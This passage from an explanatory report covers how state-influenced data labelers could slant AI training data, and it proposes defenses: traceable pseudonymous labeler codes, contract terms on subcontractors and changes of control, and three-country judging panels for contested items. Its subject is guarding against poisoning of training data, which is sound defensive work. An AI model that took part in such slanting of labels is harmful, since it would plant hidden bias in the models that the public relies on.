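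If every supplier recorded who labeled what, a developer that found three slanted answers from one labeler could look up her other work and remove it before the next training run. But a breach like Mercor's could expose these records to a hostile government. The supplier could give each labeler a permanent code and send the developer only the code, country and language. It would keep the names in a separate system and disclose them only for an investigation.

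Even without a law, a developer could require its supplier by contract to keep these records, separate labeling from review, name its subcontractors and report any change of control, such as the two at Toloka. Contracts between developers and suppliers are mostly confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how common such terms are. Publicly known contract terms mostly bind the labelers, who must accept monitoring and keep the work secret.

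For contested subjects, a developer could also require that the three people who judge each item live in three different countries. A state that controlled every labeler in its territory would then have at most one vote in three, which could decide the result only when the other two labelers disagreed. The rule would work for English, Spanish or French, but for a language whose speakers nearly all live in one country, the developer might not find enough labelers elsewhere.
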